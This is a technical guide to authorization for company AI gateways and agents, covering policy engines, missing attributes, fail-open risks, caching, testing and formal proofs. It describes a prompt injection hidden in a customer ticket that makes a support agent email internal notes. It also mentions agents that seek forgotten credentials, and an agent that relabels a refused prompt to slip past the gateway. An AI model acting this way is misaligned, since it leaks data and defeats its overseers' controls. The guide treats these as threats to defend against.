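| *Identity Management for Agentic AI* | OpenID Foundation white paper | October 2025 |
| NIST concept paper | Draft; comments closed 2 April | February 2026 |
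| Actor profile, by McGuinness | Individual IETF draft; expiry date 1 November 2026 | April 2026 |
| Actor chains, by Prasad and colleagues | Individual IETF draft; expires 17 December 2026 | June 2026 |
| NIST's ten principles | Blog post; practice guide planned | October 2026 |

NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) was still inviting comments on the project in November, as *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* shows ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI). The example company can adopt token exchange now, but it should keep chain handling in the login service so that it can change the format later without rewriting R4.

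### Do roles and attributes assume predictable callers?

Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026) object in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* that role- and attribute-based schemes "assume deterministic software execution" and weren't designed for agents that plan and choose tools as they go. They work for SuperAgentX AI, which has a stake in the answer, but their objection deserves a reply.

A decision point evaluates each request it receives, so it doesn't need to predict its callers, and neither employees nor language models are deterministic. R2 produces the same decision for a request whether the caller followed a script, an impulse or a language model's plan.

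An agent's unpredictability causes more trouble earlier, when someone decides which rights to grant it. The usual advice is to give each caller only the rights it needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to do that when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will require. An agent with too few rights keeps failing, but one given extra rights to prevent those failures may use them in ways nobody considered. NIST warns that agents may try several paths to a goal and even look for forgotten credentials.

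Raghav and colleagues propose an alternative that is itself a set of attribute rules. Their engine compares the caller, action, resource and circumstances with written conditions, lets denials override permits, and refuses whatever no rule allows. In one of their examples, an agent at a gas terminal may stop a transfer if a validated sensor detects a leak, but a supervisor has to approve the restart. This third answer, "approve", is a useful addition to "permit" and "deny", and a company could get a similar effect in XACML with an obligation.

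The tests by Raghav and colleagues don't settle the objection. In the main test, the engine returned the expected decision in all nine cases. In an appendix, it did so in 94.1% of 1,400 scenarios, with about 83 mismatches. Other tests measure speed. None of the tests shows how agents behave under the engine, or how an ordinary role- or attribute-based engine would do on the same scenarios. Raghav and colleagues leave delegation between agents, the subject of R4, to future work.

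A more difficult objection, from a writer on HackerNoon, is that authorization must depend on why an agent attempts an action, not just on who is attempting it. The support agent might send an internal note to the model because the product manager asked about it, or because a malicious ticket told the agent to collect such notes. R1 to R4 produce the same decision for both calls.

For narrow tasks, the company can turn the purpose into an attribute. If the token identifies the ticket that the agent is working on, a rule can require the note to be about the same customer as the ticket. Vuppala's design goes further and records one agent, one account, one dashboard and one permitted action, which the system accepts only once.

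Broader purposes need interpretation. Raghav and colleagues use a language model to convert an employee's sentence into an action, a resource and an "intent", while the surrounding software supplies the employee's identity so that a manipulated prompt can't change it. They report one example, in which every field was correct. Like a rule that relies on a classifier's label, a rule that relies on inferred intent can produce a wrong decision when the inference is wrong.

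### Checking every step of an agent's work

The usual reply to the problem of unpredictability is to make a new decision each time the agent wants to do something. The HackerNoon article includes a demonstration with OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, and Cedar, a policy language with its own decision engine. It places an enforcement point just before the agent's tools:

1. The agent receives a goal and plans some steps with the help of a language model.
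2. It proposes the first step, such as changing a file.
3. The enforcement point intercepts the step and sends a request to the Cedar decision point.
4. If the decision is a permit, the tool runs and the agent uses the result to plan its next step.
5. If the decision is a denial, the tool doesn't run. The agent receives the reason, and sometimes a hint about what might be allowed, and makes a new plan.

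The sample policies allow safe reading, protect certain resources from changes, and allow some actions only after further conditions are met. The demonstration shows that a developer can add such checks to an existing framework without putting access rules in the agent. The article does not report how often agents find an acceptable alternative or how often they keep trying to reach the forbidden result.

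Its author presents this as a replacement for role-based control, which he describes as a decision made once and then assumed to hold. But a gateway can also look up a caller's roles at every step. How often the gateway checks matters more here than whether it uses roles or attributes, though attributes can also reflect what has changed since the last step. Each check adds some delay.

Telling an agent why a request was refused is risky if the agent controls the value that caused the refusal. For example, if a support agent sets its own labels and learns that the gateway refused a prompt because the label "internal" was too high, it may resend the same text marked "public". The label should come from the document system, and the gateway should keep the highest label from earlier steps. It is safer to suggest a remedy that depends on someone else, such as a manager's approval.

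Approvals lose their value if agents request them constantly. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send someone so many login prompts that they eventually accept one. Rittenhouse and Johnson would let low-impact actions run unattended if confidence is high, and send high-impact ones to a person for approval. For risky requests, Vuppala recommends a confirmation that the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a security key.

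### Permitted calls that add up to harm

Even with a check at every step, each decision concerns one call, and a series of permitted calls can cause harm. Suppose a customer's ticket contains hidden text that tells the support agent to include recent engineering notes in its reply. The agent is working for the product manager, who has internal clearance:

1. The agent reads the ticket, as it may.
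2. It retrieves the internal notes, which she may also read.
3. It sends them to the general EU model, and R1 to R4 permit the call.
4. It emails the model's answer to the customer, which is part of its job.

R4 checks the person who gave the agent its task, but the notes reach someone else. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise against giving one agent the dangerous combination of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The company could have the support agent draft the message and an employee send it. It could also have the email system block any message based on internal notes, but then the agent couldn't answer customers whose problems appear in those notes.

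Carrying labels from one step to the next doesn't help when documents are harmless separately but sensitive together. Suppose an agent reads internal notes from all six departments about cancelled contracts, postponed hiring and office leases. Together they may reveal that the company plans to close its US office, which only people with confidential clearance should know. Every note is labelled internal, so a gateway that keeps the highest label will label the agent's summary internal too. Booth and colleagues list as open questions how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result.

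## Handling missing attributes, errors and delay

A decision point needs the caller's region to apply R2, but that attribute is sometimes missing. Suppose an analyst joins the Paris office and receives confidential clearance before the personnel office has entered her region. She sends a confidential forecast to the general model on US servers. R1 permits the call because her clearance is high enough. R2 should deny it, but the decision point has no region to compare.

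### One request in three engines

In XACML, each reference to an attribute has a setting called `MustBePresent`. If the setting is true and the attribute is missing, the expression evaluates to Indeterminate. If the setting is false, the policy decision point (PDP) treats the missing attribute as an empty bag and continues.

The company's version of R2 stops the call under either setting, because OASIS specifies that `string-one-and-only` returns Indeterminate for an empty bag. Deny-overrides then also returns Indeterminate, which the outer policy turns into a denial.

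The `MustBePresent` setting matters if R2 is worded differently. An author might write R2 for the US models as "deny if the prompt is confidential and the caller's regions include the EU". If `MustBePresent` is false, a missing regions attribute gives an empty bag, which doesn't include the EU, so R2 is NotApplicable and the forecast goes to the US. XACML 3.0 requires the author to choose true or false for every reference. In the ACAL draft, Legg and Dangerville make the setting optional, with false as the default, which shortens policies but makes this mistake easier to make.

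XACML also lets the PDP return Indeterminate with the names of the attributes it lacked, so that the PEP can look them up and send the request again. The company's outer policy prevents this retry because it turns every Indeterminate into a denial.

In **Rego**, the company's version of R2 uses `not same_region`, so it denies the call. If R2 instead compared the two regions with `!=`, OPA would permit the call without reporting an error. Setting `default allow := false` wouldn't prevent this, because R1 permits the call and no rule denies it, so `allow` is true.

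Some programs send an empty string instead of omitting the field. That usually leads to a denial, since an empty string doesn't equal "US". But if the catalogue also has an empty string for the model's region, the two values match and R2 doesn't apply.

**agentgateway** is a gateway for calls to models and tools, with rules written as short expressions in the Common Expression Language (CEL). According to agentgateway's *HTTP authorization*, it treats an expression that it can't evaluate as false. Administrators can attach rules to a single model, so R2 could take either of these forms for the US copy of the general model:

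```yaml
- require: 'request.headers["x-label"] in ["1", "2"] || jwt.region == "US"'

- deny: 'request.headers["x-label"] == "3" && jwt.region != "US"'
```

Here `jwt` is the caller's signed token. The two rules give the same result whenever the token contains a region. If the region is missing, the `require` rule fails and the gateway refuses the call. The `deny` rule also fails, but its failure doesn't block the request, and an `allow` rule for R1 lets it through. agentgateway's documentation warns about this difference and recommends `require` for mandatory conditions.

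The Cedar policy language has the same weakness. Its engine ignores a policy that causes an error, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), so a `forbid` policy that fails because the region attribute is missing doesn't block the request.

| Engine | How the author writes R2 | Does the forecast reach the US? |
|---|---|---|
| XACML | Deny if the two regions differ, using `string-one-and-only` | No |
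| XACML | Deny if the caller's regions include the EU; `MustBePresent` false | Yes |
| XACML | The same, with `MustBePresent` true | No |
| Rego | Deny if region `!=` region | Yes |
| Rego | Deny if `not same_region` | No |
| agentgateway | `deny` | Yes |
| agentgateway | `require` | No |

### Writing rules that survive a missing value

In Rego, agentgateway and Cedar, a rule that fails on a missing value generally has no effect. The caller doesn't get access that the rule would have granted, but may get access that it would have denied. Policies should therefore state what must be true for access to be granted, and not rely on a denial that needs the attribute. R2 then becomes "a call may proceed only if the prompt isn't confidential or the caller and the model are in the same region".

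OASIS gives a similar warning about a rule that permits access unless the caller is a credit risk. If the PDP can't find out whether the caller is one, it may grant access. The value may be missing by accident, but a caller might also hide it through privacy settings, or someone might take down the server that stores it. OASIS keeps denial rules in the language because they can be very efficient, but recommends avoiding them where possible.

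In Rego, the company could write R1 to R3 like this:

```rego
package modelcalls

default allow := false

allow if {
  is_number(input.user.clearance)
  input.user.clearance >= input.label
  region_ok
  model_ok
}

region_ok if input.label in {1, 2}
region_ok if input.user.region == data.catalogue[input.model].region

model_ok if input.model in {"general-eu", "general-us", "small-eu"}
model_ok if {
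  input.model == "security-us"
  input.user.department == "security"
  input.user.check_current
}
```

A condition fails if any value it needs is missing. The rules also name the three models open to every department, so a fifth model stays closed until someone adds it. When all the attributes are present, the policy permits the same 407 cases as before. It no longer shows which rule stopped a call, but the company can keep R2 and R3 as separate `deny` rules to explain refusals.

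If the directory stops supplying anyone's region, OPA with `!=` in R2 permits 444 cases, including 37 that it should deny. With the new policy, it permits 370 and denies 37 legitimate cases, in which people send confidential prompts to models in their own region. Both policies produce 37 errors, but employees who can't work will call the help desk, whereas a disclosure may go unnoticed.

Likewise, a rule that requires the status "active" is safer than one that denies access to employees with the status "dismissed", because it also blocks people whose record has disappeared.

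### Three kinds of enforcement point

The PDP can also return a result other than Permit or Deny. OASIS defines three kinds of PEP, which differ in how they treat such results:

- A **base PEP** follows Permit and Deny. The standard leaves its behaviour undefined for NotApplicable and Indeterminate.
- A **deny-biased PEP** allows access only if the result is Permit.
- A **permit-biased PEP** refuses access only if the result is Deny.

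The choice matters for the 148 cases in which no rule applies. If the company uses only the inner policy, without the outer one that turns these results into denials, the PEPs behave as follows:

| PEP | Allows | Refuses | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 407 | 309 | 148 |
| Deny-biased | 407 | 457 | 0 |
| Permit-biased | 555 | 309 | 0 |

A permit-biased PEP admits all 148 cases. The caller's clearance is below the prompt's label in each, so R1 no longer restricts anyone. It would also send the Paris analyst's forecast to the US, because the inner policy returns Indeterminate for it. With the outer policy in place, the three kinds of PEP give the same result in all 864 cases, as long as the PDP returns an answer.

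The bias also matters when a PEP can't carry out an obligation. Under OASIS's wording, a permit-biased PEP denies access only if it can perform any obligations that come with the denial. If a denial requires a log entry and the log server is down, the PEP lets the call through.

OASIS notes that many web servers treat NotApplicable as permission. It considers this safe only in a closed environment, where every application formats its requests exactly as the rules require. A model gateway rarely meets that condition, because providers often offer one model under several names. The standard isn't fully consistent, since its security advice also requires a PEP to deny access without an explicit Permit, which would rule out permit-biased PEPs. The company should use a deny-biased gateway and keep the outer policy as well.

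### When the decision point doesn't answer

If the PDP crashes or the network fails, the gateway gets no result. It can then either refuse every call (fail closed) or allow every call (fail open).

Failing closed stops work during an outage. At ten calls per employee in an eight-hour day, the company makes about 750 calls an hour, most of them presumably legitimate. An hour's outage would block them all and stop the company's customer-service agents too.

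A gateway that fails open enforces no rules during an outage, so all 864 cases go through, including the 457 that the rules should stop. Of those 457, 205 are among the 216 cases for the security model. In an ordinary outage the harm might be small, because most employees send the same prompts as on any other day. But someone who wants to make a forbidden call can cause an outage by flooding the PDP with requests. OASIS says a properly designed system shouldn't make a wrong decision because an attacker deleted messages between its components, and a gateway that fails open doesn't meet this standard.

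As a compromise, an OPA sidecar can keep making decisions when the bundle server is down by using the last known good copy of its rules, held in memory or in a saved bundle. If OPA itself is down, that copy doesn't help, but the gateway can try a second OPA server, since OASIS allows a deny-biased PEP to consult another PDP.

If a government ordered the company to suspend a model, as happened with Fable 5, a sidecar with yesterday's copy of the rules would still permit calls to it. The company therefore needs to set a maximum age for the copy.

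The gateway can also allow some calls when the decision point is down. R1 to R3 permit a public prompt to any of the three ordinary models for all 72 profiles, which makes 216 cases. The gateway can let employees make these calls without breaking a rule, as long as it can still verify the login and the label. It can't do this for agents, because R4 requires checking the agent's grant.

The right choice depends on how much damage a wrong call could do. The company might decide as follows:

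| Model | How long the gateway accepts old rules | What it allows after that |
|---|---|---|
| Small, EU | 24 hours | Public prompts from employees |
| General, EU and US | 1 hour | Public prompts from employees |
| Security, US | 10 minutes | Nothing |

Some vendors make a similar distinction. Cerbos sells a decision point for gateways, and *Fine-grained authorization for AI gateways* (Olivier, 2026) describes a setup that fails closed for "high-capability agents" and has a "safe-degradation path". The article doesn't specify that path, but one option would be to allow only public prompts.

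### How long decisions take

Access control adds delay in three main ways: evaluating the rules, looking up attributes, and sending the request to the PDP and getting the decision back. Published comparisons of engines often cover only rule evaluation.

*Cedar* (2024), a paper by the language's developers, compares Cedar with Rego and with OpenFGA, an open-source engine for relationship-based access control. The developers built three sample applications in each language and checked that all three engines gave the same answers. For each data point, they timed 100,000 requests on an Amazon cloud server, excluding network handling and data loading. The table shows the times in microseconds for one application, which controls access to shared documents, as the numbers of users, groups, documents and folders each grew from 5 to 50.

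| Engine | Median | Time within which 99% of requests finished |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 to 5 | Under 10 |
| OpenFGA | 89 to 219 | 283 to 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 to 676 | 391 to 1,933 |

Across the three applications, Cedar's median was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego's and 29 to 35 times faster than OpenFGA's.

These figures probably overstate the difference for the example company. All three applications follow chains of membership, such as a user in a group inside another group, whereas R1 to R3 have no such chains. Cedar and OpenFGA have built-in support for chains, while the Rego policies had to search for them at each request. The developers acknowledge that working out the chains in advance greatly improves Rego's scaling. The test also used OPA 0.61, now more than two years old, and an OpenFGA data store that its own developers consider unoptimised. It included no XACML engine, so a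 company considering one would need to time it with its own rules.

In any case, Rego's slowest median is under a millisecond, and the network can easily take longer. Suppose an agent's task needs 800 decisions, one after another:

| Time per decision | Added to the task |
|---|---|
| 0.005 ms (Cedar's evaluation alone, with 50 of each item) | 0.004 seconds |
| 0.676 ms (Rego's evaluation alone, with 50 of each item) | 0.5 seconds |
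| 5 ms (for example, a PDP in the same data centre) | 4 seconds |
| 30 ms (for example, a PDP in another region) | 24 seconds |

Moving the PDP closer saves 20 seconds, far more than changing the language. If each of the 800 steps is a model call that takes two seconds, the task lasts almost 27 minutes and the slower PDP adds only 1.5%. If each step is a file operation that takes 20 ms, the task lasts 16 seconds without checks and 40 seconds with the slower PDP. A sidecar is therefore most useful for agents that make many quick tool calls.

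### How long a dismissed employee keeps access

A gateway can save time by storing a decision and reusing it for identical requests. It must tie each stored decision to the caller, the agent, the model and the prompt's label. Without the label, a permit for a public prompt would also admit a confidential one.

Caching delays the removal of access. Suppose the gateway keeps decisions for 60 seconds, and OPA downloads new rules and a list of active employees every 120 seconds:

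1. At 12:00:00, OPA downloads the list. A moment later, an administrator removes a dismissed employee from it.
2. At 12:01:59, the employee sends a prompt. OPA still has the old list and permits the call, and the gateway stores the decision.
3. At 12:02:00, OPA downloads the new list, but the gateway continues to use the stored decision.
4. At 12:02:59, the stored decision expires, and the gateway refuses the employee's next call.

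The employee can therefore continue for up to 180 seconds, during which a script sending one prompt a second could send about 180 prompts. This total depends on the longest interval between OPA's download attempts, which the Go documentation site pkg.go.dev lists as `max_delay_seconds`. A sample configuration from OPA sets it to 20 seconds, which would reduce the total to 80 seconds. But if one download fails under the 120-second schedule, the total rises to 300 seconds. If the bundle server stays down, the employee keeps access until the saved rules reach their maximum age.

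A nightly directory update or an eight-hour token can add far more delay than this. When someone is dismissed, the personnel office should therefore notify the administrators of both the login service and the list of active employees without waiting for the nightly update.

Cerbos advertises that revoking access "takes effect on the next call", but a voice conversation with a model can run over one open connection, with no next call to check. If the gateway checks access only at the start, a dismissed employee can continue until the connection closes. The gateway can limit this by rechecking open sessions, for example every five minutes, and closing those that no longer have permission. The wait for the next check then adds at most five minutes to the other delays. Olivier lists these mid-session checks among the things that Cerbos policies can control.

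For model calls, caching may not be worth the extra minute of access. In the 27-minute task above, a 60-second cache could reduce 800 decisions to about 27 if the model and label stayed the same, saving about 23 seconds with the slower PDP. The company could reasonably cache decisions for frequent tool calls that do little harm and request a new decision for every call to the security model.

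## Testing the rules and auditing the decisions

The company should check its rules for mistakes before it releases a new version, and testing single cases is the easiest way to start.

### Single cases and coverage

OPA's command `opa test` runs every rule whose name begins with `test_` and reports the ones that fail. These two tests cover the finance analyst who sends her confidential results to the general model:

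```rego
package modelcalls_test

import data.modelcalls

analyst := {"department": "finance", "region": "EU",
            "clearance": 3, "check_current": true}

catalogue := {"general-eu": {"region": "EU"},
              "general-us": {"region": "US"}}

test_us_copy_refused if {
  modelcalls.allow == false with input as {"user": analyst, "model": "general-us", "label": 3}
    with data.catalogue as catalogue
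}

test_eu_copy_permitted if {
  modelcalls.allow == true with input as {"user": analyst, "model": "general-eu", "label": 3}
    with data.catalogue as catalogue
}
```

The first test compares the answer with `false` instead of using `not modelcalls.allow`. If someone misspells the package name or forgets the default value, `allow` is undefined, and a test with `not` would pass without testing anything.

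Suppose the company adds a third test, in which a marketing employee in the US sends an internal prompt to the security model. She has internal clearance and an expired identity check, so OPA should refuse. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) describes policy coverage, the percentage of policies that the test requests involve. R1, R2 and R3 now each apply in at least one test, so the company's coverage is 100% when counted in rules.

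Despite that figure, all three tests would still pass if someone changed R1 to permit calls regardless of the caller's clearance, because none of them has a caller whose clearance is too low. The change would permit the 148 cases that the company relies on the default to refuse.

### Running every case

With only 864 cases, the company can run them all. This stops being practical after a few more attributes:

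| Extra yes-or-no attributes | Cases | Time at 1,000 decisions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 864 | Under a second |
| 10 | 884,736 | 15 minutes |
| 20 | About 906 million | 10 days |
| 30 | About 928 billion | 29 years |

Testing the rules for all 40 agents takes only 3,456 cases (864 × 2 × 2), because R4 depends on two further facts about a call, whether the agent's grant covers it and whether the token does.

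Missing values need their own cases. Counting "missing" as one more value of each caller attribute and of the label gives 252 profiles and 4,032 cases. The company can check all of them to confirm that removing a value never turns a refusal into a permit. The version of R2 that compares regions with `!=` fails this check.

The expected answers must come from a source other than the rules under test. The company's table of eight roles gives the same permissions in a different form, so a program can run both OPA packages on all the cases and list any differences. But both versions derive from the same four sentences, so a misunderstanding of R2 would appear in both. The legal and security departments therefore need to read the results too.

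### Mutation tests

Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect mistakes. A program makes one small change to the rules and runs the tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If every test still passes, the tests would also miss a similar mistake made by a person. *Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes changes such as turning a permission into a prohibition or adding a rule.

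The table shows seven mutants of the company's rules. The last column gives the chance that 20 different cases, picked at random from the 864, include at least one that reveals the fault.

| Change to the rules | Cases with a different result | Do the three tests detect it? | Chance with 20 random cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit-overrides replaces deny-overrides | 169 | Yes | 99% |
| R1 ignores clearance | 148 | No | 98% |
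| Someone deletes R3 | 121 | Yes | 95% |
| R3 denies only callers who are outside security and also lack a current check | 66 | No | 80% |
| Someone deletes R2 | 37 | Yes | 59% |
| R2 no longer covers the security model | 1 | No | 2% |
| R2 applies to labels of 3 or more, instead of exactly 3 | 0 | No | 0% |

The three tests detect half of the six mutants that change any result. No test can detect the seventh mutant until the company adds a fourth label, so somebody has to recognise that it is harmless and exclude it from the score.

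Swapping the combining algorithm is easy to detect here because it changes so many cases. Random tests will almost certainly miss the exemption for the security model, which changes only one. *Fault-Based Testing of Combining Algorithms in XACML 3.0 Policies* presents a more dependable way to test combining algorithms. A constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, finds requests for which the original policy and the mutant give different answers, and these requests are used as tests.

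Extra permissions are harder to find. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system in which several language models turn written requirements into a policy, which is then checked with tests based on the same requirements. In the first mutation experiment, those tests couldn't detect permissions that the researchers had added at random, because no requirement mentioned them.

Running all 864 cases leaves a similar gap. If someone adds a rule that permits calls by `head@example.com`, no result changes, because the cases contain departments and clearances but no names.

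### Proving a statement about every request

Formal analysis can close this gap. The company might want to prove that no confidential prompt leaves its caller's region. Let *c* be the caller's clearance, *l* the prompt's label, *r* the caller's region and *m* the model's region. *S* means that the call is to the security model, *d* that the caller works in security, and *k* that the identity check is current. The rules become:

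permit = (*c* ≥ *l*) ∧ ¬(*l* = 3 ∧ *r* ≠ *m*) ∧ ¬(*S* ∧ ¬(*d* ∧ *k*))

The analysis then looks for an exception to the statement:

violation = permit ∧ *l* = 3 ∧ *r* ≠ *m*

An SMT solver, which handles logical formulas that contain numbers and text, checks whether any values make the second formula true. None do, because whenever *l* is 3 and the regions differ, the middle part of "permit" is false, which makes all of "permit" false. This holds for any number of employees, departments or regions, and the solver doesn't have to list them.

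Under permit-overrides, the condition for "permit" reduces to *c* ≥ *l*, and the solver finds a violation. It can return a counterexample, a set of values that causes the violation, such as a finance analyst in the EU who sends a confidential prompt to the US. The author can use it to see which call to investigate.

Researchers have used such methods on access rules for about twenty years. Margrave, a research tool from 2005, represents XACML policies as decision diagrams, in which each branch tests an attribute and each end point gives a decision. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* describes how Margrave can also compare two policies and generate requests that they decide differently. Such a comparison would reveal the one case that the security-model exemption changes and the extra rule for `head@example.com`. Amazon analyses access policies in its cloud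 with Zelkova, which uses an SMT solver.

Cedar includes a tool that translates its policies into formulas. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, explain that it can decide whether two policies permit exactly the same requests, or whether everything one policy permits is also permitted by another. In Cedar, the company's rules look like this:

```cedar
permit (principal is User, action == Action::"prompt", resource is Model)
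when { principal.clearance >= context.label };

forbid (principal is User, action == Action::"prompt", resource is Model)
when { context.label == 3 && principal.region != resource.region };

forbid (principal is User, action == Action::"prompt",
        resource == Model::"security-us")
unless { principal.department == "security" && principal.checkCurrent };
```

The company can write the requirement as another Cedar policy, which it uses only for the check:

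```cedar
permit (principal is User, action == Action::"prompt", resource is Model)
when { context.label < 3 || principal.region == resource.region };
```

The tool then checks that the second policy permits everything the first one does. Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error, so Vatsa and colleagues also use the tool to check that no request can cause an error.

A policy that refuses everyone would pass the region check. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, therefore use three kinds of check:

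- A **ceiling** limits what the policy may permit, as in the region requirement.
- A **floor** lists requests that the policy has to permit. Suppose the floor says that security staff with confidential clearance and a current check may send confidential prompts to the security model. The check fails, and the counterexample is an analyst in the EU.
- A **liveness** check requires the policy to permit at least one request of a certain kind, which shows that a task is still possible for somebody.

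Rego is generally harder to analyse than Cedar. Zhou and colleagues point out that Cedar's designers deliberately limited the language so that a solver can decide such questions. Rego also forbids recursion, but its rules can search lists of any length, accept data with no fixed structure and call many built-in functions, including one that fetches data from other servers, and a solver can't predict what those servers will return.

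Individual Rego policies can still be simple enough to translate into Cedar. R1 to R3 use only comparisons and lookups, so the company could keep a Cedar copy for proofs and run the 864 cases through both versions to confirm that they agree. A proof covers only the rules, not whether the labels are correct or whether the gateway calls the model it named in its request.

### Rules drafted by language models

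Authors can ask a language model to turn a sentence like R2 into code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, tested this on 372 written access rules from an existing research collection. They used Claude in two ways. In one, a single prompt asked for Rego. In the other, a longer procedure worked in steps:

1. The model splits the sentence into parts such as the decision, subject, action, resource and condition.
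2. A program compares these parts with a list of valid values.
3. The model writes the Rego, and other programs return any errors to it for correction, up to three times.
4. The system generates tests and runs them.

A draft counted as correct if it compiled, met style rules and passed two tests, one where it should permit a request and one where it should refuse. The longer procedure succeeded for 50.3% of the sentences and the single prompt for 15.3%. Most of the difference comes from the 295 sentences for which the single prompt produced no code. On the 77 sentences that both methods attempted, the longer procedure succeeded for 90.9% and the single prompt for 74.0%.

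Even those rates don't show that the rules match what the sentences mean. If a test that should permit a request lacks a value that the generated rule requires, the system copies that value from the rule into the test, so a rule with an unnecessary condition can pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say that they measured whether the code works under their tests, not whether it fully matches the author's intent. Their figures for security errors also rest on very few examples. The single prompt produced a proper denial for three of the eight sentences that needed one, and the longer procedure did so for seven.

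Newer models still often write valid policies with the wrong meaning. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 the same 375 artificial scenarios and asked each model to write Cedar policies in one attempt. The policies were valid Cedar in 98% and 100% of scenarios, respectively, but passed every ceiling, floor and liveness check in only 34% and 31%.

In one of their examples, a finance manager can't pay anyone outside business hours. The invoice also needs approval, except when she is on the company network. If the model writes the network exception as a separate permit, managers on the network can also issue payments outside business hours.

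Feedback from a solver helps a model write more accurate policies. Vatsa and colleagues compared two methods that used the same model on 200 cases with reference policies. When the model generated policies directly, 132 matched the reference. In the other method, the model first wrote small statements of the requirements for a reviewer to approve, then used the solver's feedback to correct its policy until it satisfied them. This method matched the reference in 178 cases. Another 19 policies satisfied the approved requirements but differed from the reference because those requirements were wrong. In most of these cases, the minimum access required included access that the reference denied.

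Policies written by developers aren't a reliable standard for testing either. In *Reparo*, Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 228 public software projects and found that 40.6% to 55.7% of the developers' policies, depending on the language, failed the official validator. These failures don't prove that the running applications granted the wrong access.

Mostofa and colleagues had one set of models write new policies from each project's code and documentation, and a different set write the tests from the same material. The Rego policies gave the expected answer in 76.3% to 80.2% of tests. Using different models reduces shared mistakes, but misleading documentation can still cause errors in both the policies and the tests.

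The earlier checks can find most of the errors in these papers. Compiling the code does not catch any of the errors below, because they are all valid code.

| Error in the draft | Example | Check that can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The denial is missing | The draft omits R2 and relies on a default refusal, which R1 then overrides | A case that R1 permits and R2 should deny |
| A condition is missing | R3 omits the identity check | A test with a security engineer whose check has expired |
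| A role replaces a particular person | "The assigned reviewer" becomes any reviewer | A test with a second reviewer |
| The default value is missing | `allow` is undefined when no rule matches | A test that requires `false` |
| An exception removes another restriction | Staff on the company network can pay at night | A ceiling check on business hours |
| The requirement itself is wrong | The author forgot about European security staff | Review by someone who knows what the company intended |

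### Rules mined from past access

A company can also derive rules from records of who had access to what, which researchers call policy mining. More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, tested whether language models could do this using artificial data. A program generated subjects, objects and rules, and recorded the resulting decision for every subject-object pair. The models received the attributes and decisions and had to recover a short set of rules.

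In a first test with 225 decisions, Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfect and ChatGPT did poorly. More and Sural then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash on larger tables, with two prompts each. At 1,000 decisions, all four combinations had a precision of 1.00, so every permission the mined rules granted was in the original. At 4,000 decisions, precision ranged from 0.17 to 0.99.

In the worst case, the mined rules would have granted roughly 1,200 permissions that the original rules refused. The 64% accuracy in that case understates the problem, because refusing every request would have scored about 90%. The results were also erratic, with some combinations doing badly at 700 decisions and perfectly at 1,000. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A program can detect such errors by replaying all the original decisions, if they are available.

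Replaying can't detect mistakes in the record itself. More and Sural define a correct result as one that permits exactly the recorded permissions. Suppose the example company accidentally ran its gateway with permit-overrides for a month. Its records would show the 169 wrongly permitted cases as normal, and a perfect mining program would return R1 alone, without R2 and R3. The new policy would agree completely with the record. Mined rules are therefore a useful description of past practice, but the departments responsible still have to decide which parts of it to keep.

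### Trying new rules on live calls

Suppose the legal department wants R2 to cover internal prompts as well. Running the 864 cases shows that this would block 74 that the rules now permit, but not how often employees make such calls. A trial run can answer that:

1. The gateway sends each request to both the old and the new version, with the same attribute values.
2. It enforces the old version's decision and records both.
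3. Staff examine the differences, separating calls that only the new version would refuse from those that only it would permit.

The old rules have to remain in force throughout the trial, because a gateway with all its rules in record-only mode blocks nothing.

Rare calls may not appear in a trial. At 6,000 calls a day, a kind of call that makes up one in 10,000 has a 5% chance of being absent from a five-day trial. People also tend not to make calls they expect the gateway to refuse, so a trial reveals little about new permissions. An agent may choose a different next step after a refusal, which the trial doesn't show.

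### What a decision log needs

An investigator may ask who used a model, for whom, and under which version of the rules. An entry that answers this could look like the following:

```json
{
  "decision_id": "d-48213",
  "time": "2026-10-07T14:05:11+02:00",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "user": "manager@example.com",
  "attributes": {"department": "marketing", "region": "EU",
                 "clearance": 2, "check_current": true},
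  "label": 2,
  "label_source": "ticket-system",
  "model_requested": "general-eu",
  "model_used": "general-eu",
  "decision": "permit",
  "rules_revision": "2026-10-05.2",
  "grants_revision": "2026-10-06.1"
}
```

The entry includes the attribute values because they change. If the manager's clearance rises next month, the directory will no longer show why the gateway refused a call today. With the values and revisions on record, the company can reproduce the decision exactly.

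The decision point can't supply all of this because it has no record of whether the gateway enforced the decision or which model finally answered. The gateway has to log both under the same decision ID. It also needs to log calls for which it reused a stored decision. Otherwise, with the 60-second cache described earlier, an agent's 800 calls might leave only about 27 entries.

The sample entry leaves out the prompt. If the gateway sends OPA the whole request and OPA logs its input, the log becomes a second store of confidential text. At 600 confidential prompts a day, the log would contain 54,000 prompts after 90 working days. Those would include the finance analyst's quarterly results, even though the gateway refused to send them to the US model. If the log server is in the US, logging would move the text out of the EU, which R2 is meant to prevent.

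OPA can remove selected fields before it writes a log entry. If investigators need to check whether someone sent a particular document, the gateway can store a keyed fingerprint, a short code calculated from the text and a secret key. The same text always gives the same code, so an investigator can calculate the document's code and search for it in the log. Someone who reads the log without the key can't test guesses about short prompts. The method finds only exact copies, because changing a single word changes the code. A company that needs full prompts for some investigations can keep them separately, in the right region, with a short retention period and stricter access than the decision log.

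### Access reviews

People keep permissions they no longer need, and agents keep grants for tasks that have ended. A periodic review finds these leftover permissions, but attribute rules make the review harder because the company first has to compute who has access. Listing all 12 permissions for each of 600 employees would give managers 7,200 lines to check, and many managers would approve them without reading.

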